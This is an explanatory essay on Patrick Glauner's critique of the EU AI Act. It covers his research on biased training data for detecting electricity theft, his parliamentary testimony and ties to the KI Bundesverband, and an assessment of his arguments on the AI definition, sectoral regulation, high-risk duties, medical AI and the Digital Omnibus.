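# Patrick Glauner's critique of the EU AI Act

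## Glauner's career, his research on biased data and the law he criticises

Patrick Glauner is professor of artificial intelligence at Deggendorf Institute of Technology, a university of applied sciences in Bavaria. Since May 2021 he has argued before parliamentary committees and at parliamentary events against the AI Act, which sets common rules for AI across the EU. In Luxembourg in 2022, he called the proposed regulation unnecessary, warned of massive overregulation and expected Chinese and American companies to gain from it, according to his university's press release *THD-Expertise auch in Luxemburg gefragt* (2022).

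Glauner's background is in computer science, not law. He was a fellow at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and earned his doctorate at the University of Luxembourg, where he worked on detecting electricity theft. He then held AI posts at Krones, a Bavarian maker of bottling machinery, and at the data consultancy Alexander Thamm. He has been a professor in Deggendorf since 2020. He also runs a consulting firm, skyrocket.ai GmbH, which he founded, according to Deggendorf Institute of Technology's *DigiHealthDay Speaker* biography.

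### Detecting electricity theft from biased data

Power grids suffer technical losses from electrical resistance in lines and transformers. Non-technical losses are mostly theft by customers who tamper with meters, bypass them with a cable or bribe the person who reads them. The rest come from faulty meters and billing errors. In *Large-Scale Detection of Non-Technical Losses in Imbalanced Data Sets*, Glauner, Boechat and colleagues (2016) cite estimates that non-technical losses reach up to 40 per cent of all distributed electricity in countries such as Brazil and India. To confirm a case, the provider has to send a technician, which is expensive. It therefore wants a model that picks out the customers worth a visit, and the results of past visits are the obvious training data.

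The 2016 study used a Brazilian provider's records of about 700,000 customers, with 31 million monthly consumption readings and 400,000 inspection results. Some of Glauner's co-authors worked for CHOICE Technologies, which had its own theft-detection product. The team compared three detectors. The first was the company's set of 14 hand-written rules. The second applied the same rules with fuzzy logic, which lets a customer partly match a rule. The third was a support vector machine, a learning algorithm that looks for the widest gap between two groups of examples.

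Accuracy is a misleading measure here because most inspections find nothing. Among 990 regular and 10 irregular customers, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99 per cent of the time. The team instead used the area under the curve (AUC), on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The company's rules scored below 0.5, worse than guessing, at every proportion of theft tested. Tuning raised the fuzzy system slightly above 0.5, and the best support vector machine also scored slightly above it. With theft at 5 per cent, the support vector machine caught 74 per cent of the irregular customers and wrongly flagged 64 per cent of the regular ones. Per 1,000 customers, that means finding 37 of 50 cases and making 608 wasted visits. The fuzzy system flagged fewer customers, catching 23 per cent of the irregular ones and wrongly flagging 13 per cent of the regular ones,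 but both had an AUC of 0.55.

Glauner and his co-authors saw two likely reasons. The models looked only at consumption, and the inspected customers might not represent everybody else.

Inspectors do not choose customers at random. Glauner, Migliosi and colleagues (2017), in *Is Big Data Sufficient for a Reliable Detection of Non-Technical Losses?*, illustrate the resulting bias with a large city by the sea and a small one inland. The weather inland varies more over the year, so consumption does too. These swings trigger inspections, and most of the inspection records come from the small city. This is called covariate shift, which means that the mix of customers in the training data differs from the mix the model will be used on, while the link between a customer's features and theft stays the same.

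To measure the shift, the team used a larger Brazilian data set with 3.6 million customers and 820,000 inspection results. Some 620,000 customers had been inspected at least once and about 3 million had never been inspected. The team labelled the inspected customers 1 and the others 0, then trained a decision tree to predict the label from a feature such as location. If the inspectors had chosen customers at random, the tree could have done no better than chance. The team scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect result. Location scored highest, at 0.22, followed by customer class (residential, commercial, rural and so on) at 0.16. All six features together reached 0.27. An earlier rule of thumb treats 0.2 as the threshold for a shift. Only location passed this threshold on its own, and only narrowly. The team showed that the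 sample was skewed but did not measure how much worse the theft predictions became as a result.

An invented example shows how the damage can arise. Consumption has suddenly dropped for 2,000 customers, 1,000 in the city and 1,000 inland. Half of these city customers are stealing, but only one in ten of the inland ones is, because the weather explains most drops there. The true share of thieves is therefore 600 in 2,000, or 30 per cent. Inspectors visit 100 of the city customers and 900 of the inland ones, and find 50 thieves in the city and 90 inland, or 140 in 1,000 visits. A model trained on these results, with only the drop in consumption to go on, will put the chance of theft at 14 per cent. It will therefore rate the city customers as poor candidates for a visit, although half of them are stealing. A data set ten times as large would lead to the same 14 per cent if the visits were split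 between city and inland in the same proportions.

The standard correction gives each inspected customer a weight:

$$w = \frac{\text{share of this kind of customer in the population}}{\text{share of this kind of customer among the inspected}}$$

City customers make up 50 per cent of the population but only 10 per cent of the visits, so each inspected city customer is given a weight of 5. Each inspected inland customer is given a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The 50 city thieves now count as 250 and the 90 inland thieves as 50, out of a total weight of 1,000, and the estimate returns to 30 per cent. This works only if the inspected customers in each place resemble the uninspected ones, which they will not if technicians went to the most suspicious houses first. The estimate also depends heavily on a few visits. If the inspectors had found 60 thieves in the city instead of 50, it would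 have risen to 35 per cent.

Glauner, State and colleagues (2018), in *On the Reduction of Biases in Big Data Sets*, tried the correction on 150,700 Brazilian customers, each with 24 monthly readings before the latest inspection. They corrected for the rarity of irregular customers, for location and for customer class. This gave each customer three weights, some of which noisy data can make far too large. The team combined the weights with the harmonic mean, which is closer to the smaller values than an ordinary average is. Weights of 5 and 1, for example, combine to about 1.7 instead of 3. This method reduces the effect of outliers but does not give the exact ratio that the theory requires.

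| Biases corrected | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.595 |
| Rarity of irregular customers | 0.644 |
| The same, plus location | 0.714 |
| The same, plus customer class | 0.740 |

The fully corrected model would rank an irregular customer above a regular one about 74 times in 100, up from 60. That is a solid gain for messy industrial data, and the models were being added to commercial software. But all 150,700 customers had already been inspected, so the improvement may be smaller for customers who never had been. The team had no unbiased test set and planned to pick one by hand.

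Glauner, Valtchev and State (2018) make the point more generally in *Impact of Biases in Big Data*, using the American presidential election of 1936 as an example. The magazine *The Literary Digest* mailed ten million questionnaires, mainly to addresses from car registrations and phone directories. Car and phone owners were richer than average. From 2.3 million replies, the magazine predicted a landslide for the Republican, Alfred Landon, but Franklin D. Roosevelt won by a landslide. George Gallup had forecast the result from about 3,000 interviews. The three researchers draw the technical lesson that a smaller but more representative data set can beat a bigger one.

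Glauner draws no lesson for legislation in these papers. In September 2022, he objected to a requirement in the first draft of the AI Act, telling a committee of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, that complete data sets without errors or bias do not exist. He did not mention his own research in that opening statement, which the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022) gives in full.

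### The AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament voted for it in March 2024, and science.lu (2024) published comments from Glauner and two other researchers that month. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It is horizontal regulation, which means it applies one set of rules to a technology in every field where people use it, and its duties become stricter as the risk increases.

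The AI Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. It allows high-risk AI systems under conditions. These include AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Providers must manage risks, check their data, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. Before sale, each system must pass a conformity assessment, which providers carry out themselves for most of the listed purposes. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. Under a separate chapter, developers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

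| Part of the Act | Start date in the 2024 text |
|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed purposes | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

The Digital Omnibus, the EU initiative to simplify its digital laws, postpones the last two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In February 2026, KI Bundesverband's *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026), a guide for start-ups, still gave 2 August 2026 as the date the whole Act would apply.

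### Parliamentary appearances and affiliations

Glauner's known appearances before parliaments on AI and its regulation are these:

- 6 May 2021: a joint meeting of the European affairs committees of the Bundestag and the French National Assembly, fifteen days after the Commission's proposal. The other experts in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 189* (2021) are Antoine Bordes of Facebook's AI laboratory in Paris, Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University and Irina Orssich of the European Commission.
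- 5 and 6 May 2022: the launch event of the research service of Luxembourg's parliament. The Chambre des Députés' *Compte rendu des séances publiques numéro 06* (2022) describes a conference on those dates, open to the public, about science and politics in parliaments. It was apparently the same event, and so not a committee hearing on the Act.
- 26 September 2022: the digital committee of the Bundestag, as one of eight experts. He stood in at short notice for Daniel Abbou of the KI Bundesverband, the German AI Association.
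- 15 May 2024: the digital committee again, six days before the member states gave the Act their final approval.
- 23 March 2026: the same committee, by then also responsible for state modernisation, on the bill that applies the Act in Germany.

According to his university profile, he has also advised the European Parliament.

He usually speaks at these hearings as a professor, but he has other interests in the subject, including a commercial one, which he discloses. In a footnote to *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (Glauner, 2022), the paper that grew out of his 2021 evidence, he states that he advises companies on AI strategy and on building and running applications. In his written statement for the latest hearing, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (Glauner, 2026), he also discloses work for governments and advice on regulatory questions. It is hard to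 say whether this interest gives him more reason to oppose the law or to support it, because a consultant loses business when clients drop AI projects for fear of the law but gains business when they need help to comply with it.

Glauner's tie to the KI Bundesverband matters more, because the association represents AI companies and lobbies on the AI Act. KI Bundesverband's *European Policy* page lists him as one of three steering committee members of its task force on AI regulation, which is meant to give German AI entrepreneurs a voice in the legislative process. Deggendorf Institute of Technology's *Deggendorf expertise in demand in the Bundestag* (2021), a translated press release, lists him as deputy head of the Bavarian group of the "AI Feder Association", apparently the same body. In September 2022 he told the committee that he had advised on the association's written statement.

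His testimony and the association's are therefore not independent of each other. His 2021 paper cites a KI Bundesverband position paper in support of its case, but it is doubtful that this counts as a second opinion. The overlap recurred in March 2026. The Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2026) shows that the centre-right CDU/CSU group proposed both Glauner and Robert Kilian, who represented the association and is also listed on the page as a member of that steering committee. The nomination itself is not unusual, since parliamentary groups proposed all seven experts who were not heads of public authorities. But neither the 2021 footnote nor the 2026 statement mentions the association. His membership does appear in the Bundestag's lobby register, where the *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) also lists no lobbying clients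 and no lobbying expenses for 2025.

Glauner told the French and German committees in 2021 that AI should have no legislation of its own, which goes further than the association's public position. The association says on its European policy page that it believes regulation can help companies develop AI products, provided that it stays flexible and gives them legal clarity.

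## Does AI need a law of its own?

In his 2021 paper, Glauner builds the case against a separate AI law in five steps:

1. AI has no exact and generally accepted definition, because it overlaps with fields such as statistics and signal processing.
2. The Commission had to write a definition anyway, and its definition covers almost all software.
3. Sectoral regulation already governs dangerous uses, such as those in medicine, aviation and nuclear power. It mostly disregards how engineers build the systems.
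4. AI is usually a small part of a larger system. A horizontal law for that part alone would duplicate duties and cause disputes over who is responsible.
5. New rules should therefore cover only novel uses that no existing law reaches. They should not mention AI, since somebody may later do the same thing by other means.

The complaint about the definition is separate from the complaint about duplication. Lawmakers could define AI perfectly and still regulate a heart monitor twice.

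### What counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) of the 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software that was developed with a technique listed in Annex I and could generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, "influencing the environments they interact with". Annex I listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation.

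Glauner tests the proposal's definition of AI on software that computes a mean. Because the mean is a statistical procedure, he concludes that the proposal classifies the software as AI. In September 2022 he told the Bundestag's digital committee that the proposal turned every pocket calculator into AI. He passes over the requirement that a system's outputs influence its environment, which a calculator displaying a mean hardly does. But if a shop orders stock according to its mean daily sales, its software is making a prediction, and the proposal would have covered it. Glauner exaggerated with the calculator, but he was right that the definition covered a great deal of ordinary software.

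People who wanted an AI law agreed with Glauner that its definition of AI was broad. Michael Backes, head of the CISPA research centre for information security, told the same hearing that the definition covered a large part of all software, if not most of it, according to the Bundestag transcript. He still thought the law could be an important step towards legal certainty. Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, and colleagues also criticised the breadth of the definition in a 2021 assessment of the proposal.

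However, most of this software would not have been subject to new duties, because the heavy ones applied only to high-risk systems. Glauner's warning of unforeseeable risks for every company using or developing software therefore depends on how broad the high-risk categories are.

The final Act dropped the list of techniques. Its Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. The system may adapt after deployment but need not. Glauner had pointed out in a footnote that the proposal covered only software, although engineers can also build AI purely in hardware. The term "machine-based" closes that gap. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. It describes inference as including the ability to derive models or algorithms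 from data.

The calculator is now clearly outside the definition, because a programmer wrote the rule "add the numbers and divide". The shop's forecast is harder to place. Suppose the shop predicts every day's sales with a single number $c$, and chooses the $c$ that would have given the smallest squared error on its past sales $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The answer is the mean:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - c)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

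The software has fitted a model with one parameter to data. Linear regression does the same with a few more parameters, perhaps for the weather and the day of the week, and a neural network may have billions. The mathematics has no point where statistics becomes AI, which supports Glauner's claim that no exact definition exists.

In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines that exclude simple systems from the Act's definition of AI. They exclude software that calculates a population average from a survey, and forecasts based on a historical average, even where these forecasts technically count as machine learning. A passage on mathematical optimisation also excludes established methods such as linear or logistic regression, on the ground that they do not go beyond basic data processing.

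Logistic regression turns weighted features, such as income and past defaults, into a probability. Banks have long used it to score borrowers, and credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list. It is unclear whether the exclusion applies to a bank's scoring model or only to regression as an aid to optimisation. The guidelines are not binding and reject any automatic classification of systems.

| Is it an AI system? | Displays a mean | Forecasts sales from a mean | Scores borrowers by logistic regression |
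|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 proposal | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 Act with recital 12 | No | Doubtful | Yes, on a plain reading |
| 2025 guidelines | No | No | Doubtful |

In May 2024, before the guidelines existed, Glauner told the Bundestag's digital committee that the text had grown from 120 to 450 pages while the boundary of AI was still very vague. The *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024) gives his statement in full. The boundary is no longer vague for his own example of the mean, but it still is for the scoring model. This vagueness does little harm where a system would have no duties anyway, but where the boundary lies can determine whether a bank's regression model falls under the high-risk rules.

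Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society organisation that studies automated decisions, wanted the definition to stay broad. At the 2022 hearing she argued that a system's risk does not depend on its complexity. Her example was SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud. She said it was very simple, and a court still stopped it on human rights grounds. She added that a narrow definition would reward companies for avoiding advanced methods. Jonas Andrulis, founder of the AI company Aleph Alpha and a critic of the draft, asked at the same hearing whether it mattered if somebody discriminated using punch cards.

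Müller and Andrulis share Glauner's premise that the technique should not matter. But rules that do not mention AI would not necessarily reduce regulation. The Act's definition of AI covers a lender that uses a neural network to make decisions but not one that does the same job with a hand-written points table. If lawmakers moved the same duties into a technology-neutral lending law, both lenders would have to comply. Glauner's proposal reduces the burden only if the rules for each use are also lighter than the Act's, and he would have to argue for that separately.

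### Horizontal or sectoral rules

Glauner does not oppose all regulation, and told the committee so in 2022. He wanted lawmakers to sharpen the rules for each sector where AI raises new questions. He said almost everything that endangers life and limb already has sector-specific rules.

Robert Kilian of the KI Bundesverband, for example, told the 2024 hearing that Germany's minimum requirements for banks' risk management have for some years obliged banks to validate and test AI systems that model credit risk. At a January 2024 press briefing transcribed by the Science Media Center (2024), one expert listed medical devices, banking, lending and insurance as fields where the AI Act adds to existing law without being coordinated with it. In the expert's view, the duplication creates unnecessary bureaucracy that harms innovation. This support for Glauner's position comes from outside the KI Bundesverband,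 to which he and Kilian both belong.

Kilian Groß, who headed the Commission's unit for AI policy, defended the Act before the committee in 2024. He described it as product legislation that applies across sectors and is strictly risk-based, meaning that regulation should never go further than the risk justifies. Researchers at the University of Cambridge had backed the risk-based approach in 2021. Ebers has since argued that the Act applies this approach inconsistently, because it relies on fixed categories and does not weigh a system's risks against its benefits.

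Groß's main argument for common rules was the single market. A provider that meets the Act can sell its product in every member state. National governments may restrict how people use AI, but they may add their own product requirements only where the Act allows it. Separate laws for each sector could achieve this too if the EU passed them all, but a gap in any sector would leave room for national rules.

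Glauner had already replied to this argument in 2022. Commission officials, he said, kept telling him that without the Act Europe would soon have 20 or 27 national AI laws. He did not think that would be bad, because member states would compete with one another. This is hard to reconcile with his other objections. A small company that struggles with one long regulation would struggle more with several, and each of them would still be a law specifically on AI. By March 2026 he valued uniformity more. In his written statement, he praised the German bill for adding no requirements to the Act and so respecting the harmonised market.

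The final Act is less horizontal than the dispute suggests. One of its two groups of high-risk systems consists of products that other EU laws already regulate, as the German AI expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme (2024) notes in a summary.

For cars, ships and aircraft, lawmakers largely took the route that Glauner recommends. Most of the Act does not apply to these products directly, but the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it updates each sector's rules. Kilian told the committee that many companies in these industries had not yet noticed this. Medical devices come under both the Act and their own sector's rules, so they better support Glauner's complaint about duplication. In 2026 he was still asking the EU to use the Digital Omnibus to remove double regulation, and to question the Act as a whole.

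His argument is weakest for the other group, the stand-alone systems with listed purposes. Medicine, aviation and nuclear power have authorities that approve products or plants for safety, but recruitment software has no equivalent. Employment law forbids an employer to discriminate, but it does not generally require the software's maker to test for discrimination before selling it. The danger is to people's rights or livelihoods, while Glauner's examples of existing regulation mostly concern physical safety. He accepted in 2022 that "high risk" should include state uses that seriously affect fundamental rights, but he did not say which sectoral law covers them.

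Lina Ehrig of the Federation of German Consumer Organisations told the 2024 hearing that consumers gain a right under the Act to an explanation of AI decisions and a right to complain to the authorities about violations. Her examples of AI that affects consumers were credit scoring and telephone hotlines that analyse callers' emotions. However, the right to an explanation applies mainly to decisions that are based on listed high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects.

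These rights also need an office that handles complaints. In a statement for the March 2026 hearing, Sombetzki (2026) of AlgorithmWatch still called for an effective complaints system so that people can exercise their rights under the Act. Sectoral laws could grant the same rights, and data protection law already contains some related ones. But lawmakers would have to write them into the rules for each sector, and Glauner does not propose this in his paper.

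### Prohibited and high-risk uses

Glauner argues that the proposal worded the prohibitions in Article 5 too broadly. He would ban specific uses, whatever the technology, after first checking whether criminal law or the GDPR already forbids them. For example, he writes that Article 5 could prohibit a search engine that runs on a possibly unrepresentative database, because its results might affect people.

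The text does not support Glauner's reading. The prohibition he cites applied to subliminal techniques used in order to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. A skewed database is not a subliminal technique, and a search engine's operator does not normally intend to distort anybody's behaviour. The final Act also bans purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, and it no longer requires an intent to distort behaviour if the techniques have that effect. But it requires significant harm, and an ordinary search engine still falls outside the ban.

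Social scoring is a better example of his concern. In 2022 Glauner wanted to ban governments from scoring citizens but thought private scoring was often harmless. He described a hotline that detects a caller's mood and puts angry callers through sooner. The 2021 proposal banned social scoring only by or for public authorities, while the final Act also covers companies. The ban applies only where a score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to a disadvantage in an unrelated context. A slightly longer wait for other callers is unlikely to qualify. But the Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk, so a hotline that infers a caller's mood from the voice could face all the duties for high-risk systems. Glauner would probably call that excessive, but Ehrig cited such hotlines as a reason to protect consumers.

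Glauner suspects that some bans repeat existing law, and testimony from an advocate of a stricter ban supports him. Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch, who wanted Germany to ban biometric identification in public spaces without exception, told the 2024 hearing that the GDPR already forbids private companies to use it, and that recital 39 of the AI Act acknowledges this. In his view, German law also gave the police no basis for using it. He still wanted an explicit ban, to remove any doubt.

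Ehrig gave a practical reason for a separate AI law. She said that people can in theory use the GDPR against video surveillance by private operators but can hardly exercise their rights in practice. Complaints about such surveillance regularly top the data protection authorities' statistics. Glauner's proposed check would therefore have to cover the enforcement of existing law as well as its existence.

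On Article 6, which sets out which systems are high-risk, Glauner again asks for concrete uses without reference to AI. He also objects that the proposal does not define "safe", although many machine learning methods have inherent statistical uncertainty. In 2022 he returned to the search engine example, telling the committee that every Google search would be high-risk because a user could theoretically suffer psychological harm from the result. He expected the share of high-risk systems to approach 100 per cent.

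Joachim Bühler of the TÜV association, whose members test and certify products, cited estimates of 5 to 15 per cent at the same hearing. TÜV companies stand to earn money from testing AI, but Vieth-Ditlmann, who had no such interest, cited the same range in 2024. Both were passing on other people's estimates, and the true share depends on which systems count as AI.

The wording of the proposal also contradicts Glauner's forecast. A system was not high-risk merely because it could cause harm, and general web search fell into neither high-risk group.

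Glauner's general point about unclear boundaries applies more strongly to the final text. Lawmakers added an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. It does not cover systems that profile people. The exception exempts some harmless software, but providers have to judge for themselves whether it applies. Oliver Suchy of the German Trade Union Confederation had advised against such case-by-case assessments in 2022, out of concern for workers.

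Glauner gives automated lending as his example of contradictory and duplicate requirements. Lending still comes under two sets of rules, but the final Act reduces this problem for banks by letting them meet some of its duties through the internal controls that financial law already requires. Financial supervisors also generally remain responsible for banks' high-risk systems.

### The rules Glauner found missing

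Although Glauner called the proposal too broad, he also criticised it for leaving out liability, military applications and transitional arrangements for existing systems. He regretted that it no longer specifically addressed social networks, as earlier drafts had, because he saw a realistic danger of AI influencing society there.

The EU has since done what he recommended on liability. In 2022 he told the committee that the decades-old product liability rules did not cover many digital products. He wanted new rules for all products, which he thought would also settle the questions about AI. The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024 that expressly covers software, including AI, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it. The Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

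Under its transitional rules, the final Act generally covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, with stricter rules for systems that public authorities use. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Glauner's complaint about military AI still applies. The EU chose to regulate social networks through a sectoral law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their recommendation systems.

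### Would sectoral law catch biased training data?

Glauner's research on electricity theft offers a test of his claim that existing law is enough. The detectors learned from data on customers whom inspectors had chosen, who were not representative of the rest. Banks have a similar problem, because they only find out whether people repay if they lend to them.

Article 174 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation already requires a bank that uses statistical models to rate its borrowers for capital purposes to build them on data that represent its actual borrowers or exposures. The rule does not mention AI, and it applies to logistic regression and neural networks alike. It is close to what Glauner proposes, but it exists to keep banks solvent. Because rejected applicants are not actual borrowers, a model can satisfy the rule and still underrate people from a group to which the bank has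 rarely lent.

The AI Act requires the training data of high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative for their intended purpose. If a bank uses a model to assess applicants, the data must be sufficiently representative of applicants. For credit scoring, the Act adds a protection that the capital rule does not provide.

Welfare fraud is even more like electricity theft, since past investigations can serve as training data there too. At the 2022 hearing, Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch AI organisation ALLAI, described the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an AI system wrongly classified tens of thousands of people as potential fraudsters. Equality and human rights law already applied to the Dutch authorities, and in a separate case a court stopped another system, SyRI. This supports Glauner's view that AI does not operate in a legal vacuum, but the court stepped in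 only after the government had introduced SyRI. For systems that authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, the Act requires providers to examine the data for bias before the systems go into service.

The Act would probably not cover the electricity-theft detectors Glauner worked on, even if a European electricity company used them. Its high-risk list includes safety components of the electricity supply, but choosing which customers to inspect for theft has nothing to do with keeping the supply safe. The list's categories for police forces and benefits offices would not cover the company either. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with serious consequences, but sending a technician is unlikely to count as one. The company could keep training its model on the customers its inspectors happened to visit, under either the Act or Glauner's alternative.

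## What the duties mean for high-risk systems, medical AI and general-purpose models

In his 2021 paper, Glauner called the duties for high-risk systems disproportionate. He compared technical documentation, registration in an EU database and incident reporting with the demands on nuclear plant operators or aircraft developers. Article 64 of the proposal gave authorities access to providers' data and documentation. He wrote that to carry it out, the Commission would practically have to gather the AI expertise of all Europe's companies and universities in the authorities and invest hundreds of billions of euros in infrastructure. He expected safety-critical AI in healthcare to become nearly impossible in the EU.

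### Nuclear plants, aircraft and hundreds of billions of euros

Providers can sell most high-risk AI systems without a public authority's permission. A provider of recruitment software, for example, checks its own system, signs a declaration and sells it. By contrast, a nuclear plant needs a state licence to operate, and the EU's aviation safety agency has to certify a new type of airliner before airlines can fly it.

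Registration is a light duty. The provider enters its contact details, the system's purpose and a short description in a database. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is exempt. Providers must also report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The MDR already sets similar deadlines for device makers.

The documentation duty is much heavier. The file must cover the system's design, the origin of its training data, the test results, the risk management and the arrangements for human oversight, and the provider must keep it for ten years. Robert Kilian, who also runs the AI testing company CertifAI, told the 2024 hearing that conformity assessment worried companies more than anything else. He said carmakers have known their approval procedures for years and can choose from many consultants, while AI providers face new procedures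 and documents. Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German Startup Association welcomed a common legal framework but did not want a start-up's first five employees to work on compliance, according to the Bundestag transcript.

Lawmakers softened the data requirement that Glauner criticized in 2022. The final Article 10 requires data to be error-free and complete only "to the best extent possible".

His figure of hundreds of billions is much harder to defend. Article 64 let authorities inspect training data, remotely if necessary, and ask for source code when they needed it to assess a system. It did not require them to rebuild or run every system in Europe. The final text, now in Article 74, limits access to what an authority needs for its tasks and lets it see source code only after other checks have proved insufficient.

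Glauner gives no calculation. In 2021 the Commission expected each member state to need between one and 25 full-time staff, or at most 675 people across the EU. That may be too few. Lajla Fetic, an expert on AI governance, pointed out in 2024 that BaFin, the German financial supervisor, spends several hundred million euros a year, though she did not know whether AI supervision would cost as much. If all 27 member states each set up an AI authority costing €400 million a year, they would together spend €10.8 billion a year and take more than 18 years to reach €200 billion.

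The costs for companies are less certain. The Commission estimated in 2021 that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs equal 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. A study for the Commission put the cost of a new quality management system, the company's written procedures for design, testing and corrections, at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for upkeep. *AI omnibus* (2026), published by the European digital industry's trade association, DIGITALEUROPE, puts the duplicate costs for a typical small or medium-sized machinery maker at up to €600,000 in the first year.

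| Estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Compliance and verification for one average system | €9,000–14,500 |
| Study for the Commission, 2021 | Setting up a quality management system | €193,000–330,000 |
| DIGITALEUROPE, 2026 | Duplicate first-year costs of a smaller machinery maker | Up to €600,000 |

These are all forecasts, and they measure different things. DIGITALEUROPE also represents companies that want lighter rules, and its figure is an upper limit. Still, the Commission's low figure applies only to a company that already has most of the procedures in place. A software start-up entering a regulated field could easily pay twenty times as much. That is a serious burden, though far smaller than that of building an airliner.

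### Diagnostic software under two laws

Glauner expects a great deal from AI in medicine. He reviewed the field in a 2021 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, and published his critique of the proposal in a book that forecasts rapid progress in healthcare through AI and other technologies. He wants the Commission to focus on how AI can improve people's prosperity and quality of life. He cites as a model DeinHaus 4.0, a Bavarian project to help people live longer and more healthily at home.

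He also writes that the safety-critical category includes most healthcare applications of AI. The final Act is narrower. Emergency triage is listed as high-risk, but software that schedules operating theatres or drafts doctors' letters normally isn't. The Act also exempts AI developed solely for scientific research.

Diagnostic software is usually high-risk. Suppose a company sells a program that has learned from past scans to mark suspicious spots in the lungs, and a radiologist then decides what to do. The classification takes three steps:

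1. The program is a medical device under the MDR, because its maker intends it for diagnosis.
2. The MDR puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher. If a wrong decision could cause serious harm, as a missed tumour could, the class rises to IIb or III. From class IIa upwards, a notified body has to assess the device. This is an independent testing organisation, such as a TÜV company, that a public authority has approved for the task.
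3. Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes an AI system high-risk if it is a product under one of the listed EU laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside assessment of the product. The program meets both conditions.

The company now has duties under both laws.

| Matter | Already in the MDR | Added by the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Safety and performance for patients | Risks to fundamental rights, such as worse results for one ethnic group |
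| Data | Clinical evidence for the intended use | Checks on the origin, representativeness and bias of training and test data |
| Records | A technical file | Details of the model and its training, and automatic logs |
| Oversight | Instructions and safe operation | A design that lets the doctor question, override or stop the system |
| Incidents | Reports of harm to health | Reports of breaches of fundamental rights |

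The AI Act's data checks do more than duplicate the MDR's requirements. If most of the training scans came from one hospital that treats mainly heavy smokers, the program could do badly on other patients, much as Glauner's theft detectors were trained on an unrepresentative set of customers. A good clinical evaluation under the MDR might reveal this, but the AI Act also requires the company to look for the problem in the training data.

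The Act avoids much duplicate paperwork. The company keeps one technical file and signs one declaration of conformity for both the Act and the MDR. It can add the AI procedures to the quality management system that the MDR already requires, so it does not have to pay for a new one. It also goes through one conformity assessment, in which the notified body follows the MDR procedure and checks the AI requirements at the same time.

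But a single assessment can still involve much more work. The notified body may examine the training data, order further tests and, if the data fail the requirements, insist that the company retrain the model. It also needs staff who understand machine learning. Fetic, who supported the Act, told the 2024 hearing that the medical device rules were already complicated enough and that the AI Act now added to them. In his written evidence, *Stellungnahme*, Kilian (2024) warned that double approval procedures would slow companies down and add high costs.

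Glauner's forecast that medical AI would become nearly impossible cannot yet be tested against the Act, because these duties do not apply until 2 August 2028. Experience under the MDR gives some reason to doubt it. Researchers in the Netherlands counted 100 AI products for radiology on the European market in 2020 and 173 in 2023, so companies kept launching medical AI while the EU was tightening its device rules and negotiating the AI Act. The count does not prove that the MDR is easy to meet, because some of the products had certificates under the older, less strict device rules.

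A company that has sold at least one unit of a model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This protects existing products but could also discourage companies from improving them. The effect Glauner predicts would appear first in new products and major updates, so even August 2028 will not provide a clean test of his prediction.

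### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) partly answered Glauner's call for the Omnibus to end double regulation. It postpones the high-risk duties by 16 months for the listed purposes and by a year for regulated products. According to the preamble, the duties were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Glauner had complained of the burden from the start, but the preamble attributes it to late preparation rather than to the duties themselves.

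Machinery makers gained most from the Omnibus, which moves AI requirements for machinery into the sector's own product rules, as the AI Act already does for cars and aircraft. Without this change, the Act's high-risk duties would have applied to machinery alongside those rules, as they will to medical devices. Machinery makers will still have to meet AI requirements, because the Commission must add ones equivalent to the Act's to the machinery rules by August 2028.

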